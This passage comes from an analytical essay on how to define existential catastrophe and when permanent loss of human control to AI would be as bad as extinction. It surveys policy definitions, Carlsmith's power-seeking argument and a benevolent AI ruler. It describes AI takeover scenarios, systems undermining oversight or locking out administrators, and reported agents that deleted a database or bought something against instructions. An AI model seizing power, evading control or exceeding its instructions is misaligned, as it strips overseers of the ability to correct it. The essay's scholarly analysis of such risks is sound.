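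Here EV(now) is the expected value of the future on present evidence, EV(*C*) is the expected value given that the event *C* happens, and EV(*X*) is the expected value given that humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. The fraction α is less than 1. Greaves suggests 90 per cent but thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable. She does not mind that the choice is somewhat arbitrary, because the concept of existential catastrophe is similarly vague. A future consisting mostly of suffering could be worse than extinction, in which case the loss would exceed 100 per cent and meet the test for any α.

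Under this definition, a takeover by a regime that humanity has a slight chance of escaping is an existential catastrophe, because it destroys most of the expected value of the future when it happens. A later escape does not change that. If the hope of escape then disappears, Cotton-Barratt and Ord count that as a second existential catastrophe, because most of the remaining expected value is lost with it. The second loss may be very small compared with the first, but it qualifies because the definition compares each loss with the expected value that remained just before it.

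### Potential lost

Bostrom and Ord both speak of "potential", but Convergence Analysis notes that Ord deliberately did not specify how the set of possible futures determines it. The most literal reading is that humanity's potential is the value of the best future still possible. Greaves rejects this reading with a case called "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian government takes over the world. Its structure and technology make it highly likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1 per cent chance that people will overthrow it. The best future still possible is as good as before, so on the literal reading humanity has lost no potential, although nearly all of its realistic prospects are gone.

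Even extinction might leave potential intact on this reading, since Greaves points out that a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity down to the last atom. Counting only realistic possibilities would rule this out, but a possibility is realistic when its probability is high enough. Once probabilities matter, there is no good reason to treat a 1 per cent chance and a 90 per cent chance of the same future alike.

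Greaves also considers defining humanity's potential as the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. But many of the scenarios that worry people are catastrophes because humanity would not follow that course. If everyone could bring down a dictatorship by refusing to obey on the same day, but nobody expects them to, humanity's potential would be almost undamaged by this definition. Greaves concludes that potential is best understood as equivalent to expected value, and that it would be less confusing to talk about expected value instead.

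Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that Bostrom's definition measures loss against the most optimistic future humanity could reach, so failing to achieve a huge improvement is itself a catastrophe. A definition based on expected value instead measures loss against what humanity could reasonably expect, so someone with low expectations will find less to lose.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the measures differ. Suppose extinction is worth 0, the present outlook 50 and the best possible future 100. Suppose also that an AI takeover leaves a 99 per cent chance of a future worth 1 and a 1 per cent chance that people regain control and reach the best future. The expected value after the takeover is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99, which is 48.01 below the present outlook. Extinction would lose 50, so the takeover loses 96 per cent as much.

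Suppose instead that AI successors replace humanity, with a 30 per cent chance of building a civilisation worth 80 and a 70 per cent chance of building one worth nothing. The expected value is 0.3 × 80 = 24, a loss of 52 per cent. This replacement counts as an existential catastrophe if α is 0.5 but not if it is 0.9, whereas the takeover counts at either threshold. The table compares these results with those from the other two measures. For the value actually lost, it assumes that the future would otherwise have been worth exactly 50.

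| Measure | AI takeover with a 1% chance of recovery | Replacement with a 30% chance of good successors |
|---|---|---|
| Best future still possible | No loss (still 100) | 20% loss (100 falls to 80) |
| Expected value | 96% loss (50 falls to 1.99) | 52% loss (50 falls to 24) |
| Value actually lost | 99% chance of a 98% loss, 1% chance of a gain | 70% chance of a total loss, 30% chance of a gain |

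Judged by the best future still possible, the replacement is worse than the takeover. This is hard to believe, since the replacement has about twelve times the expected value. The verdict on the replacement also depends heavily on the probability, *p*, that the successors are good. The civilisation's expected value is 80*p*, so the loss exceeds half only if *p* is below about 31 per cent, and exceeds 90 per cent only if *p* is below about 6 per cent. If *p* is above 62.5 per cent, the replacement improves on the present outlook. Two people who agree about the value of each kind of successor can therefore disagree about whether replacement would be an existential catastrophe if one is slightly more confident that machines can feel.

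The size of α matters less if most possible futures are either very good or nearly worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes a comment by Bostrom that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into those two groups. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of that paper, suggested that most harmful lock-ins would leave civilisation with less than 10 per cent of the value it could otherwise have had. If so, nearly all of them would count even at α = 0.9. But this does not settle cases like the replacement, whose possible results, 80 and 0, are far apart but whose expected value is in the middle because we don't know which will occur.

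Whether a takeover counts also depends on the outlook before it. If the future were worth only 3 before the takeover, a fall to 1.99 would be a loss of about a third, and the same takeover would not count at either threshold. If AI instead locked in a tolerable version of the present world worth 30, the loss would be 40 per cent measured against an outlook of 50, which is too little at α = 0.5, but 70 per cent measured against the best possible future. Ord's view that locking in the present state of the world could be an existential catastrophe is therefore easier to defend when the loss is measured against what humanity could achieve than against what it can expect.

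### Existential eucatastrophe

If people escaped from the dictatorship, the expected value of the future would rise about as much as it had fallen. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden turn for the better at the end of a fairy tale. They call the chance of one an existential hope. The origin of life was probably a eucatastrophe, because the expected value of Earth's future may have been much larger afterwards. Greaves lists "friendly" advanced AI among possible future examples. Someone who uses this concept can describe an unlikely escape as a catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe and still hold that the takeover was worth almost any effort to prevent.

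The same action can both reduce existential risk and increase existential hope. To adapt a model of Greaves's with invented numbers, suppose that the arrival of advanced AI will lead either to a future worth 90 or to one worth 10, with equal probability. The expected value of the future is then 50. A good arrival would add 40 and a bad one would remove 40, so anything that makes the good arrival more likely both reduces risk and increases hope. But if the good arrival already had a probability of 95 per cent, the expected value would be 86. The bad arrival would remove 76 and still be a catastrophe, but the good one would add only 4, too little to be a eucatastrophe.

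Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that preparing the world for any obstacle increases existential hope, whereas working on specific threats reduces existential risk. Greaves doubts this, because the obstacles may themselves be existential catastrophes. Her doubt seems right, though the two descriptions still have different uses. A failure to do something wonderful, such as never settling space, is hard to think of as an event, so it is more natural to say that a eucatastrophe did not happen.

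### Secret lock-in

Expected value depends on probabilities, and people with different evidence will assign different ones. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, which are roughly how confident it would be reasonable to be given the available evidence. Comparing the outlook before and after an event, judged by these probabilities, cannot show whether extinction causes a loss of expected value, because extinction leaves nobody to have any evidence.

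It also fails in a case she calls "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for most people. They organise a resistance and reasonably hope to win within their lifetimes, but powerful AI has made the regime permanent, and only its inner core knows this. Judged by the public's evidence, the outlook may never fall as far as it should. If people discovered the truth, it would fall sharply then, although the discovery would have done none of the damage.

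So one has to ask what the probabilities would be supposing the event happens, rather than how they change over time. There are two ways to do this. Conditioning discards every possibility in which the event does not happen and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add to 1. Counterfactual imaging keeps fixed whatever the event does not cause. It takes the probability of each possibility in which the event does not happen and moves it to what would have followed if the event had happened.

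Suppose, again with invented numbers, that on the public's evidence the regime has a 10 per cent probability of being permanent. The future is worth 1 if the regime is permanent and 40 if it isn't, so the expected value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 40 = 36.1. Then people find overwhelming evidence that the regime is permanent. Conditioning on this discovery reduces the expected value to about 1, a loss of 97 per cent, so by that method the discovery is an existential catastrophe.

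Under imaging, the probability of permanence stays at 10 per cent. Finding evidence does not make a regime permanent, so in the possibilities where people could overthrow it before the discovery, they still could afterwards, and the evidence would be misleading. The expected value remains 36.1, and the discovery destroys none of it. This assumes that the news doesn't affect the resistance. If people who could have won gave up because of it, that would count as a loss under imaging, since the discovery would have caused it.

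The same distinction appears in Newcomb's problem in decision theory. You can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box containing a thousand pounds. A very reliable predictor has put a million pounds in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Taking one box is good evidence that the million is there, but does not cause it to be there. Taking one box is therefore the better choice under conditioning, while taking both is better under imaging. Greaves prefers imaging for defining existential catastrophe because it separates causing a disaster from learning of one. She does not think conditioning would lead people to waste resources, because they could not make the bad discovery less likely without also giving up the chance of good news about the regime.

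A definition based on evidence has difficulty with catastrophes that everyone already knows about. If a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and people have known this ever since, supposing in 2023 that it happened does not change what they expect of the future, so by then it would seem not to be an existential catastrophe. Greaves's direct answer is to use the evidence from before the takeover. Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead use objective probabilities. Even if a regime takes over in secret, the chance that it lasts forever is then high from the beginning, whatever anyone believes. These cannot be the probabilities of fundamental physics, because if physics is deterministic, the actual future always had a probability of 1. They would have to be chances like the one John F. Kennedy gave when he put the odds of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one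 out of three and even". But chemistry, biology and political science describe the world at different levels, and it is unclear which should supply the chances. Greaves therefore leans towards evidential probabilities, but allows that others might reasonably choose differently.

### What permanence adds

The test as stated so far does not require the loss to be permanent. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who, this century, creates more people than are expected to live after 2200 and tortures them all throughout their lives. They leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 things return to normal. If there are enough victims, expected value falls as much as it would from extinction, so the test counts the episode as an existential catastrophe.

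Greaves adds the word "permanent" to her preferred definition to exclude cases like the sadist's. An existential catastrophe is then an event that brings about the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. A loss is permanent in the relevant sense if the future is still much worse when one looks ahead from any later date. The sadist's harm is not permanent in this sense, because the future after 2200 is no longer much worse, even though history will always have gone worse because of the harm. Greaves excludes the torture because it is unrealistic, and because the cases that concern people in practice reduce welfare across the whole future. She does not claim that it would be less bad than extinction.

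Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, doubts that permanence is a useful idea. Ord expected dystopias to end eventually, and thought them dangerous largely because, when they did, humanity would be more likely to collapse or die out than to recover. If so, Arepo argues, nearly all the loss comes from early extinction, and a separate category of permanent dystopias adds little. If "unrecoverable" instead means only that recovery is improbable, there is no obvious probability at which to set the threshold, and civilisation might already be unrecoverable on some assumptions about the risks it faces.

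Arepo admits that the first part of this argument does not apply to a totalitarian government that rules the universe until its end. That exception may be important for AI, because the main reason to take such a long-lived regime seriously is that AI might be able to enforce it. Even then, permanence would probably be a matter of degree. One commenter on *Against Maxipok* pointed out that rational agents sometimes have reason to act at random, so an AI dictator's random behaviour could over time allow an escape. They also suggested that an AI system that kept learning might come to understand its own goals differently. These possibilities are a reason to replace "permanent" with a probability of lasting, as an expected-value definition can, but they give little reason to expect an early recovery.

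Human extinction might not be a permanent loss. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Greaves in 2024, argued that another intelligent, sentient species would very probably evolve if an asteroid killed every human. He assumed that this would take 132 million years on average and that Earth would stay habitable for a billion, which leaves only about a 0.05 per cent chance that no such species would appear in time. His average comes from doubling the 66 million years since the last mass extinction, which is weak evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. If the evolution of intelligence was extremely unlikely, as some researchers cited by Greaves suspect, his estimate is far too optimistic. His contrast with AI does not depend on that estimate, because a hostile AI that had killed everyone would still exist and would probably prevent any later species from controlling the future.

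### When extinction is a poor benchmark

Greaves's test works only for people who think early extinction would be extremely bad, an assumption she makes for simplicity. Some people reject it because they think nobody is harmed by never being born, because they give suffering much more weight than happiness, or because they think humans do more harm to other animals than good to anyone. Many of them would still want to call a permanent worldwide tyranny an existential catastrophe.

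The formula gives strange results for people who think extinction would be only slightly worse than the present outlook, or better than it. Suppose that someone values the present outlook at 50 and painless extinction at 49. Extinction would be a loss of 1, so with α at 0.5, any event that lowers the outlook by more than half a point is an existential catastrophe. If the same person values extinction at 60, the threshold becomes −5. An event that *improved* the outlook by 4 would then be an existential catastrophe, because a loss of −4 is greater than −5.

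Even people who value the future highly can hold views on which humanity's survival is bad in expectation. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers the view that value has an upper limit, which a happy civilisation in one solar system would nearly reach, but no lower limit. Roughly ten billion trillion star systems are within reach, so on this view even a minuscule chance that someone will devote all of them to producing suffering makes survival bad in expectation. The paper treats this as a problem for the view, but anyone who holds the view cannot use extinction as the benchmark for catastrophe.

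Greaves accepts that people who do not consider extinction very bad need a different benchmark, and thinks the right one depends on their reason. If their reason is the harm humans do to animals, they could compare an event with the loss of everything valuable in human lives, leaving animals out of the calculation. Someone who cares mainly about suffering would need another comparison, such as the total suffering in some agreed terrible future. The term's definition would then have the same form for everyone, but people would apply it to different sets of events.

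### Whose values the definitions contain

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that this reliance on value is a defect of the whole approach. They say the usual definitions of existential risk come from a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and the view that the best choices are often those with the best effects on the far future. Bostrom's classification counts failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, so it puts a near-term nuclear war that kills everyone in the same category as a sustainable and equal society that lasts a billion years without much new technology. Cremer and Kemp think few people would find these morally equivalent, and that a field that speaks for humanity should not depend on such an uncommon outlook.

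Definitions in terms of "potential" or "expected value" look more neutral because they leave open what is valuable, but Cremer and Kemp argue that in practice writers fill the gap with techno-utopian ideas. In his book, Ord describes humanity's potential largely through transhumanism and the settlement of space. He also counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as a disaster, which people who care most about virtue, freedom or equality might dispute. An openly transhumanist definition at least shows readers what they are being asked to accept, which an abstract one can hide even from the researcher using it.

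Cremer and Kemp also find Ord's plan circular. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe from existential risk and then work out what its potential is in a "Long Reflection". But people cannot tell whether their potential is safe until they have some idea of what it is. Ord could answer that people already know enough to rule out extinction and the worst tyrannies. Cremer and Kemp accept something like this for extinction, but they point out that guarding against other risks requires choosing between values. For example, a transhumanist regards slower technological progress as a danger, while others may worry about faster progress.

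The objection is strongest against Bostrom's emphasis on technological maturity and weaker against Greaves's formula, which doesn't mention technology or require anyone to add up happiness. An egalitarian could give the billion-year society a value of 90, in which case its permanent continuation would not be a catastrophe. A total utilitarian might give it almost no value, because it would contain so few people compared with a civilisation spread across the galaxies. Arepo favours such total views, but still complains that existing terminology counts a civilisation that lives happily on Earth until the sun dies as a catastrophe. The formula implies neither verdict. But it does assume that people can put all futures on a single scale and that extinction is close to the bottom of it, and both assumptions are easier for a total utilitarian to accept than for many others.

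Cremer and Kemp's complaint about vagueness is also partly justified. They ask how severe the destruction must be, how likely it must be to last, and how probable an event must be before it counts as a legitimate risk. Greaves uses α to specify the severity required, but lets each user choose the number. In the invented example, whether replacing humanity was an existential catastrophe depended on whether the user chose 50 or 90 per cent. Readers could therefore interpret a published estimate of existential risk very differently if it does not state its threshold or the values behind it.

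### Defining the catastrophe without values

One could reply to Cremer and Kemp by defining existential catastrophe in purely descriptive terms, without words like "value" or "desirable". In correspondence with Greaves, Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested that this might have advantages. Scientists who avoid value judgements in their work might find the subject easier to discuss. People with different values could also agree on which events count as existential catastrophes and then argue about how bad they are.

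Greaves is not convinced by either reason. She thinks scientists could keep the concept of existential catastrophe evaluative and study particular events that seem likely to fit it, such as a lock-in enforced by AI, in more neutral terms. A descriptive definition also would not remove disagreement about values. If everyone agrees on which events are existential catastrophes, they will disagree about how bad an existential catastrophe is, and if they agree that it is terrible by definition, they will disagree about which events qualify. She sees no clear advantage in having one disagreement rather than the other. Besides, the only purely descriptive definitions anyone has offered are based on extinction, and these leave out disasters that humanity survives.

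Greaves's suggestion for scientists is close to what Cremer and Kemp propose. They want to study how global catastrophes and human extinction might happen separately from the ethical questions of whether extinction would be bad and which forms of society are good or bad. They concede that risk analysis will always be partly subjective, but think that separating these subjects and stating assumptions openly would make it less so. They disagree with Greaves mainly about the name. She would keep "existential catastrophe" as a term for whatever is bad enough, while they think that attaching it to scientific estimates presents ethical conclusions as if they were findings about risk.

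Separating the question of what would happen from the question of how bad it would be works well for AI takeover. Researchers can study how likely AI systems are to seize power, whether humans could regain control, and how many people would survive, without first agreeing on the value of the future. They still need value judgments to decide that these questions deserve priority. The answers also can't settle whether a permanent takeover that spared most people would be almost as bad as extinction, because that depends on how much of the future's value requires humans to be in control of it.

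## When loss of human control is as bad as extinction

Policy documents on AI seldom discuss how much of the future's value a takeover would destroy. They usually use the term "loss of control", which broadly means that AI systems act outside anyone's control. The term can cover both a program that ignores an instruction for a minute and machines that rule forever, so comparing it with extinction requires defining it first.

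### Three official definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review led by Yoshua Bengio, counts a scenario as loss of control if general-purpose AI systems act "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". A scenario can meet this definition without anyone dying. The report notes that some experts take seriously outcomes as severe as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, while others find loss of control implausible.

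The 2025 edition instead used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still does. A path can be unclear because nobody has found it yet, so the older wording partly describes what people know. The newer wording describes how hard recovery would be, and it clearly includes disasters that humans would eventually end. The word "anyone's" also excludes the case where a small group rules the world through obedient AI systems. Nearly everyone would lose their influence, but the systems would still be under someone's control.

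Bengio's report concentrates on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. In passive loss of control, people rely on AI so heavily that they stop exercising control themselves. The Singapore Consensus includes both in its definition.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, defines loss of control much more broadly. Its definition, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), covers the risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Code lists possible causes, such as deception and self-replication, but its definition does not require that control be hard to regain or that anyone die, so taken literally it includes a failure that an engineer fixes within hours.

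California's SB 53, a 2025 law on companies that develop the most powerful AI models, uses the term "loss of control" without defining it. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These include loss of control of a model "causing death or bodily injury", so a single injury is enough. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments narrowed some kinds of incident to those that result in harm.

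The law separately defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The listed ways this could happen include the model evading the control of its developer or user. Neither provision mentions whether people could regain control.

| Definition | Can people regain control? | Does anyone have to die? |
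|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, 2026 edition | Perhaps, but only at extreme cost | No |
| EU Code of Practice | No condition, so even an easy recovery qualifies | No |
| SB 53, loss of control as a critical safety incident | No condition | No, but someone must suffer at least a bodily injury |
| SB 53, evading control as a catastrophic risk | No condition | No, since serious injuries or property losses can be enough |

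California's wording suits a law that relies on companies to recognise and report incidents within days. But it counts a loss of control only if someone is hurt, and injuries are a poor guide to the long-run future. The clause would cover an AI system that escaped control for ten minutes and broke a technician's arm, but not one that quietly and permanently acquired authority over a country's institutions without hurting anyone.

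### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to clarify the term "loss of control" by reviewing 130 works. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They used this estimate to measure severity (how many people a scenario affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and derived three degrees of loss of control from the results.

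Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is easy to contain. Stix and colleagues put its upper limit at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from a threshold the US government has used for events of national importance. Their examples include a coding system that wiped a company's database after being told to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that bought a product when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. They think such cases are too minor to count as loss of control, and that the EU Code, despite its wording, was probably not meant to cover them.

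Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios were of this kind. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, though recovery is slow.

Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. The remaining four scenarios fall into this category, and all end in human extinction.

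Stix and colleagues place the boundary of strict loss of control at existential catastrophe, which they describe as the point where humanity "loses control over its future in an absolute sense". By that description, permanent AI rule over a living population should also count as strict loss of control. But in a footnote they exclude human disempowerment from the report's scope because of its uncertain nature.

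Stix and colleagues measured severity by economic damage in dollars. Extinction is easy to price this way, and they acknowledge that this may have made it more prominent among their concrete cases. A world under permanent AI rule might have a booming economy, in which case economic damage would be a poor measure of what people had lost. They also used the same dollar figure for persistence, because the scenarios contained too little information to estimate it separately, so no scenario could be rated permanent but mild. This simplification is reasonable for emergency planning, the report's purpose, but it hides cases in which humans lose control without going extinct.

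### Disempowerment as a separate endpoint

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a preprint from October 2026, treat disempowerment as an outcome in its own right. They distinguish three endpoints, any one of which is enough for an existential outcome:

- Human extinction, in the literal sense.
- Irreversible civilisational collapse, in which the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation is permanently lost, though people may survive.
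- Permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over civilisation's course, along with every realistic means of getting it back.

The endpoints can overlap, but none of them requires another. People could be numerous and prosperous and still be permanently disempowered. Sienicki and Sienicki do not count dependence on AI, temporary delegation or a temporary loss of control as permanent disempowerment. To keep their influence, people need institutions through which they can challenge decisions, change the objectives of AI systems and revise the arrangements that govern them, but they do not need to supervise every decision.

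This classification affects how one adds up the risk. Let *E* be the event that at least one of the three endpoints occurs, and *C* a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. Then

P(*E*) = P(*E* and *C*) + P(*E* and not *C*)

As an invented example, suppose AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing such a catastrophe, and humanity would then have an 80 per cent chance of avoiding all three endpoints. The chance of an existential outcome through catastrophe is then 2 per cent. If there is also a 3 per cent chance that people become permanently disempowered without any catastrophe, the total existential risk is 5 per cent, and a study of catastrophes alone would miss more than half of it.

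Sienicki and Sienicki also insist that a low chance of recovery does not make a loss irreversible. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, by contrast, count a takeover as an existential catastrophe even if it leaves a slight chance of escape. The disagreement makes little difference to decisions about what to prevent, because both views give strong reason to avoid a takeover from which people would probably never escape.

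A more serious difficulty is that the preprint treats permanent disempowerment as sufficient by itself for an existential catastrophe, but also says that it is existential only if it curtails humanity's future potential, which is partly a value judgement. These claims conflict if disempowered people could have a future as good as the one they would have made for themselves. Listing disempowerment as a separate endpoint helps keep it from being overlooked, but doesn't show that it is as bad as extinction.

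### From lost control to existential catastrophe

The argument that losing control would be as bad as extinction has two premises: that humans lose control permanently, and that the future afterwards has little value. If both are true, nearly all the value that extinction would have destroyed is lost, even if people are still alive. The second premise is needed because losing control does not by itself determine what follows. According to the House of Lords Library, the effects would depend on the AI system's powers and objectives.

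Greaves's test, which compares an event's loss of expected value with extinction's, can express the argument in a formula. Set the value of extinction at 0 and let *V* be the expected value of the future before control is lost. Let *r* be the probability that humans regain control, *R* the value of the future if they do, and *A* its value if they do not. Then loss of control is as bad as the following fraction of extinction:

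1 − [*rR* + (1 − *r*)*A*] / *V*

This example sets *V* at 50 and *R* at 40, with *R* lower because even a successful recovery might leave some permanent damage. If *A* is 1 and the chance of recovery is 2 per cent, the loss is 96 per cent as large as extinction's. If the chance of recovery is one half, it is 59 per cent as large. If recovery is impossible but the AI makes a future worth 40, the loss is only 20 per cent as large. If recovery is impossible and the AI makes a future worth −10, because it contains more suffering than happiness, the loss is 120 per cent as large.

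*A* need not stand for anything an AI system chooses. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, because AI systems might cause enough disruption on their own. Institutions could break down so badly that no human or machine directs events. The future's value would then depend on what emerged from the disorder, and the chance of recovery might be higher than under a capable ruler determined to keep power.

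The best-known version of the argument is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He considered AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand the effects of gaining and keeping power. His argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and he gave each a probability on the assumption that the previous ones are true:

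1. It will be possible and financially feasible to build such systems: 65 per cent.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them: 80 per cent.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy: 40 per cent.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, of more than about a trillion dollars: 65 per cent.
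5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity: 40 per cent.
6. The disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe: 95 per cent.

Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5 per cent. He first released the report in 2021, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

The first five premises multiply to 5.4 per cent, and his doubts about the last, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, lower the total by only about 0.3 percentage points. A reader who accepted the first five figures but put the last at one half would get 2.7 per cent.

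Carlsmith's 95 per cent is easier to accept than it may look, because his earlier premises restrict it to disempowerment that is permanent, unintended and caused by flaws in the AI systems' objectives. The figure therefore does not apply to a voluntary handover or to an AI with good objectives. It is also only the probability that the loss will be large enough to count as an existential catastrophe, and a loss can be that large without being as bad as extinction.

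Some people would put the loss lower, even for AI systems with flawed objectives. Barnett argued that an unaligned AI civilisation might be about as valuable, by utilitarian standards, as one with aligned AI. If so, a utilitarian has no reason to accept the last premise. Christiano guessed that an unaligned AI's flourishing would recover about a quarter of the lost value, so the loss relative to a future with aligned AI would be about 75 per cent as large as extinction's. That would count as an existential catastrophe if the threshold is 50 per cent, but not if it is 90 per cent.

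The long-run comparison can also hide a large difference in what happens to people alive now. Extinction by AI would kill about eight billion people, while an AI takeover might spare many or most of them, depending on the AI's goals. If the future could contain trillions of lives, those deaths hardly affect the long-run comparison. But someone who gives much more weight to people alive now than to people who might live later will think living under AI rule is far better than dying, at least if the conditions are tolerable. For that person, even a permanent loss of control need not be nearly as bad as extinction, regardless of what the AI does with the rest of the universe.

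### When people can regain control

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates the two cases in the Safety Report's definition. If regaining control is extremely costly, governments need plans for containing the systems and recovering afterwards. If it is impossible, such plans are useless and prevention is the only remedy. He adds that even when recovery is impossible, the result will not always be extinction or catastrophe. He expects such futures to be worse than ideal and locked in indefinitely, some dystopian and others leaving humanity completely marginalised.

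A loss of control that people later reverse may cause terrible harm without being existential. Suppose people could stop a group of AI systems only by shutting down electricity and communications across several continents, and millions died before the power came back. This would meet the Safety Report's definition of loss of control and would be one of the worst events in history. But if civilisation recovered and people regained control of their future, most of what extinction would have destroyed would still be possible.

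Much smaller failures have already happened. When the coding system wiped a company's database, its users could not direct it reliably, so the case counts as loss of control under a literal reading of the EU Code. But as Stix and colleagues point out, regaining control was simple. The case therefore falls outside the 2026 Safety Report's definition, and it did not affect humanity's long-run prospects.

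However, a temporary loss of control can do permanent damage, so the length of time an AI stays in power is a poor measure of the loss. An AI system that held power for only ten years might use up something irreplaceable, kill so many people that civilisation never recovered, or send out self-copying probes that nobody could catch. People would regain control of Earth but have little left to decide. In the formula, *r* would be high but *R* would be low.

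People will not always know whether they can still recover control. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem" because it may be hard to identify when control was lost. During a slow loss, people might still be able to switch off any one AI system but no longer be able to manage without all of them at once. An official asked about each system separately could then truthfully say that humans controlled it.

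### Handing over control deliberately

Some losses of control would be voluntary. The Singapore Consensus notes that people could cause one by deliberately releasing highly autonomous AI systems. Bentham's Bulldog makes a much more cautious proposal, which is to let wiser machines make most high-stakes decisions. But if people could never regain the power to make those decisions, they would have lost control by most definitions.

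A handover of power to AI can be a catastrophe even if everyone consents to it, as in Ord's example of people who replace themselves with machines that cannot feel. If the machines waste the future, the loss is the same whether they seized power or were given it. But a deliberate handover can make waste less likely, because people who are free to refuse can test a system for decades, start with less important decisions, and stop if something goes wrong. Carlsmith's scenario has none of these safeguards, so his 95 per cent probability of existential catastrophe would be far too high for a handover made under strict conditions. It might be about right for one made in a hurry by a company or government afraid of losing a race.

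Sienicki and Sienicki's definition suggests that a realistic way to take back delegated power is a further safeguard. Someone who gives a doctor authority over her treatment has not lost control of her life if she can change doctors. Likewise, a civilisation that let AI systems run its economy would not be disempowered if it could replace them and cope with the consequences of doing so.

One reason to make a handover of control irrevocable is that people might later revoke it for bad reasons. Ulysses told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his orders because he knew that the Sirens would make him want to steer towards the rocks. Similarly, a world that had almost destroyed itself in a war might want a guardian that no later demagogue could dismiss.

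Ulysses bound only himself, and only for an afternoon, whereas a permanent handover of control to AI would bind everyone born afterwards. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a man should not be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all his later freedom. His reasoning applies more strongly when one generation gives up the freedom of all later ones. It is not conclusive, since earlier generations always make choices that later ones cannot undo, and a handover might leave later people much better off. But it is a good reason to demand much stronger evidence for an irreversible handover than for a reversible one.

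### A benevolent AI ruler

In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, machines far more intelligent than people run a civilisation for the benefit of everyone in it. Its citizens live for centuries, do almost anything they like and lack nothing. Suppose an AI system seized power against human wishes and then permanently ran the world this way, filling other star systems with similar societies.

For a total utilitarian, this could be much better than the future people would have made. *A* would be greater than *V*, so the takeover would count as a gain in the formula. The takeover would still fit Sienicki and Sienicki's description of permanent disempowerment. This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that every permanent loss of control is nearly as bad as extinction, at least for anyone who judges the future by wellbeing alone.

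One reply is that the case is very unlikely. An AI system that takes power against people's wishes has overridden them on something they care about, which is evidence that its values differ from theirs. The evidence is not conclusive, because a well-meaning system might take power to prevent a nuclear war. But people watching could not easily distinguish that system from one that used the danger of war as an excuse. Before the event, they would have to consider the average outcome across all the systems that might take power, and that average could be close to worthless even if a few of the systems would be excellent rulers.

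Another reply is that even a ruler with good intentions makes mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that in each century it has a 1 per cent chance of making an error that ruins most of the remaining future. If nobody can correct it, the chance of avoiding ruin for 10,000 years is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. If people could notice and reverse nine out of ten of these errors, the chance would be about 90 per cent. Human control would then be valuable even to someone who cared only about wellbeing, because small risks add up over long periods.

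But keeping control helps only if people correct more errors than they cause. They could overrule the AI when it was right, and an AI wiser than they are might be better at catching its own mistakes. The case for keeping control is therefore strongest while nobody knows how good the AI's judgement is, and it weakens as evidence of good judgement builds up. An AI with good values would presumably understand this, and might prefer to advise people, or to accept power that they could take back, until they had reason to trust it with more.

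### Self-government for its own sake

Many people would object to a benevolent AI ruler even if it never made a mistake. They think self-government matters, and not only because it leads to better decisions. Barrett and colleagues report one version of this view, in which losing control of an AI is a psychological harm in itself. That version is fairly weak in this case, because people who grew up under a gentle AI ruler might not feel any loss.

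The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that freedom means not being subject to anyone's arbitrary power. The slave of a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could do so whenever he liked. On this view, everyone under a benevolent AI ruler would be unfree, however they felt about it. They might choose their own work, friends and beliefs, but only because the AI allowed it.

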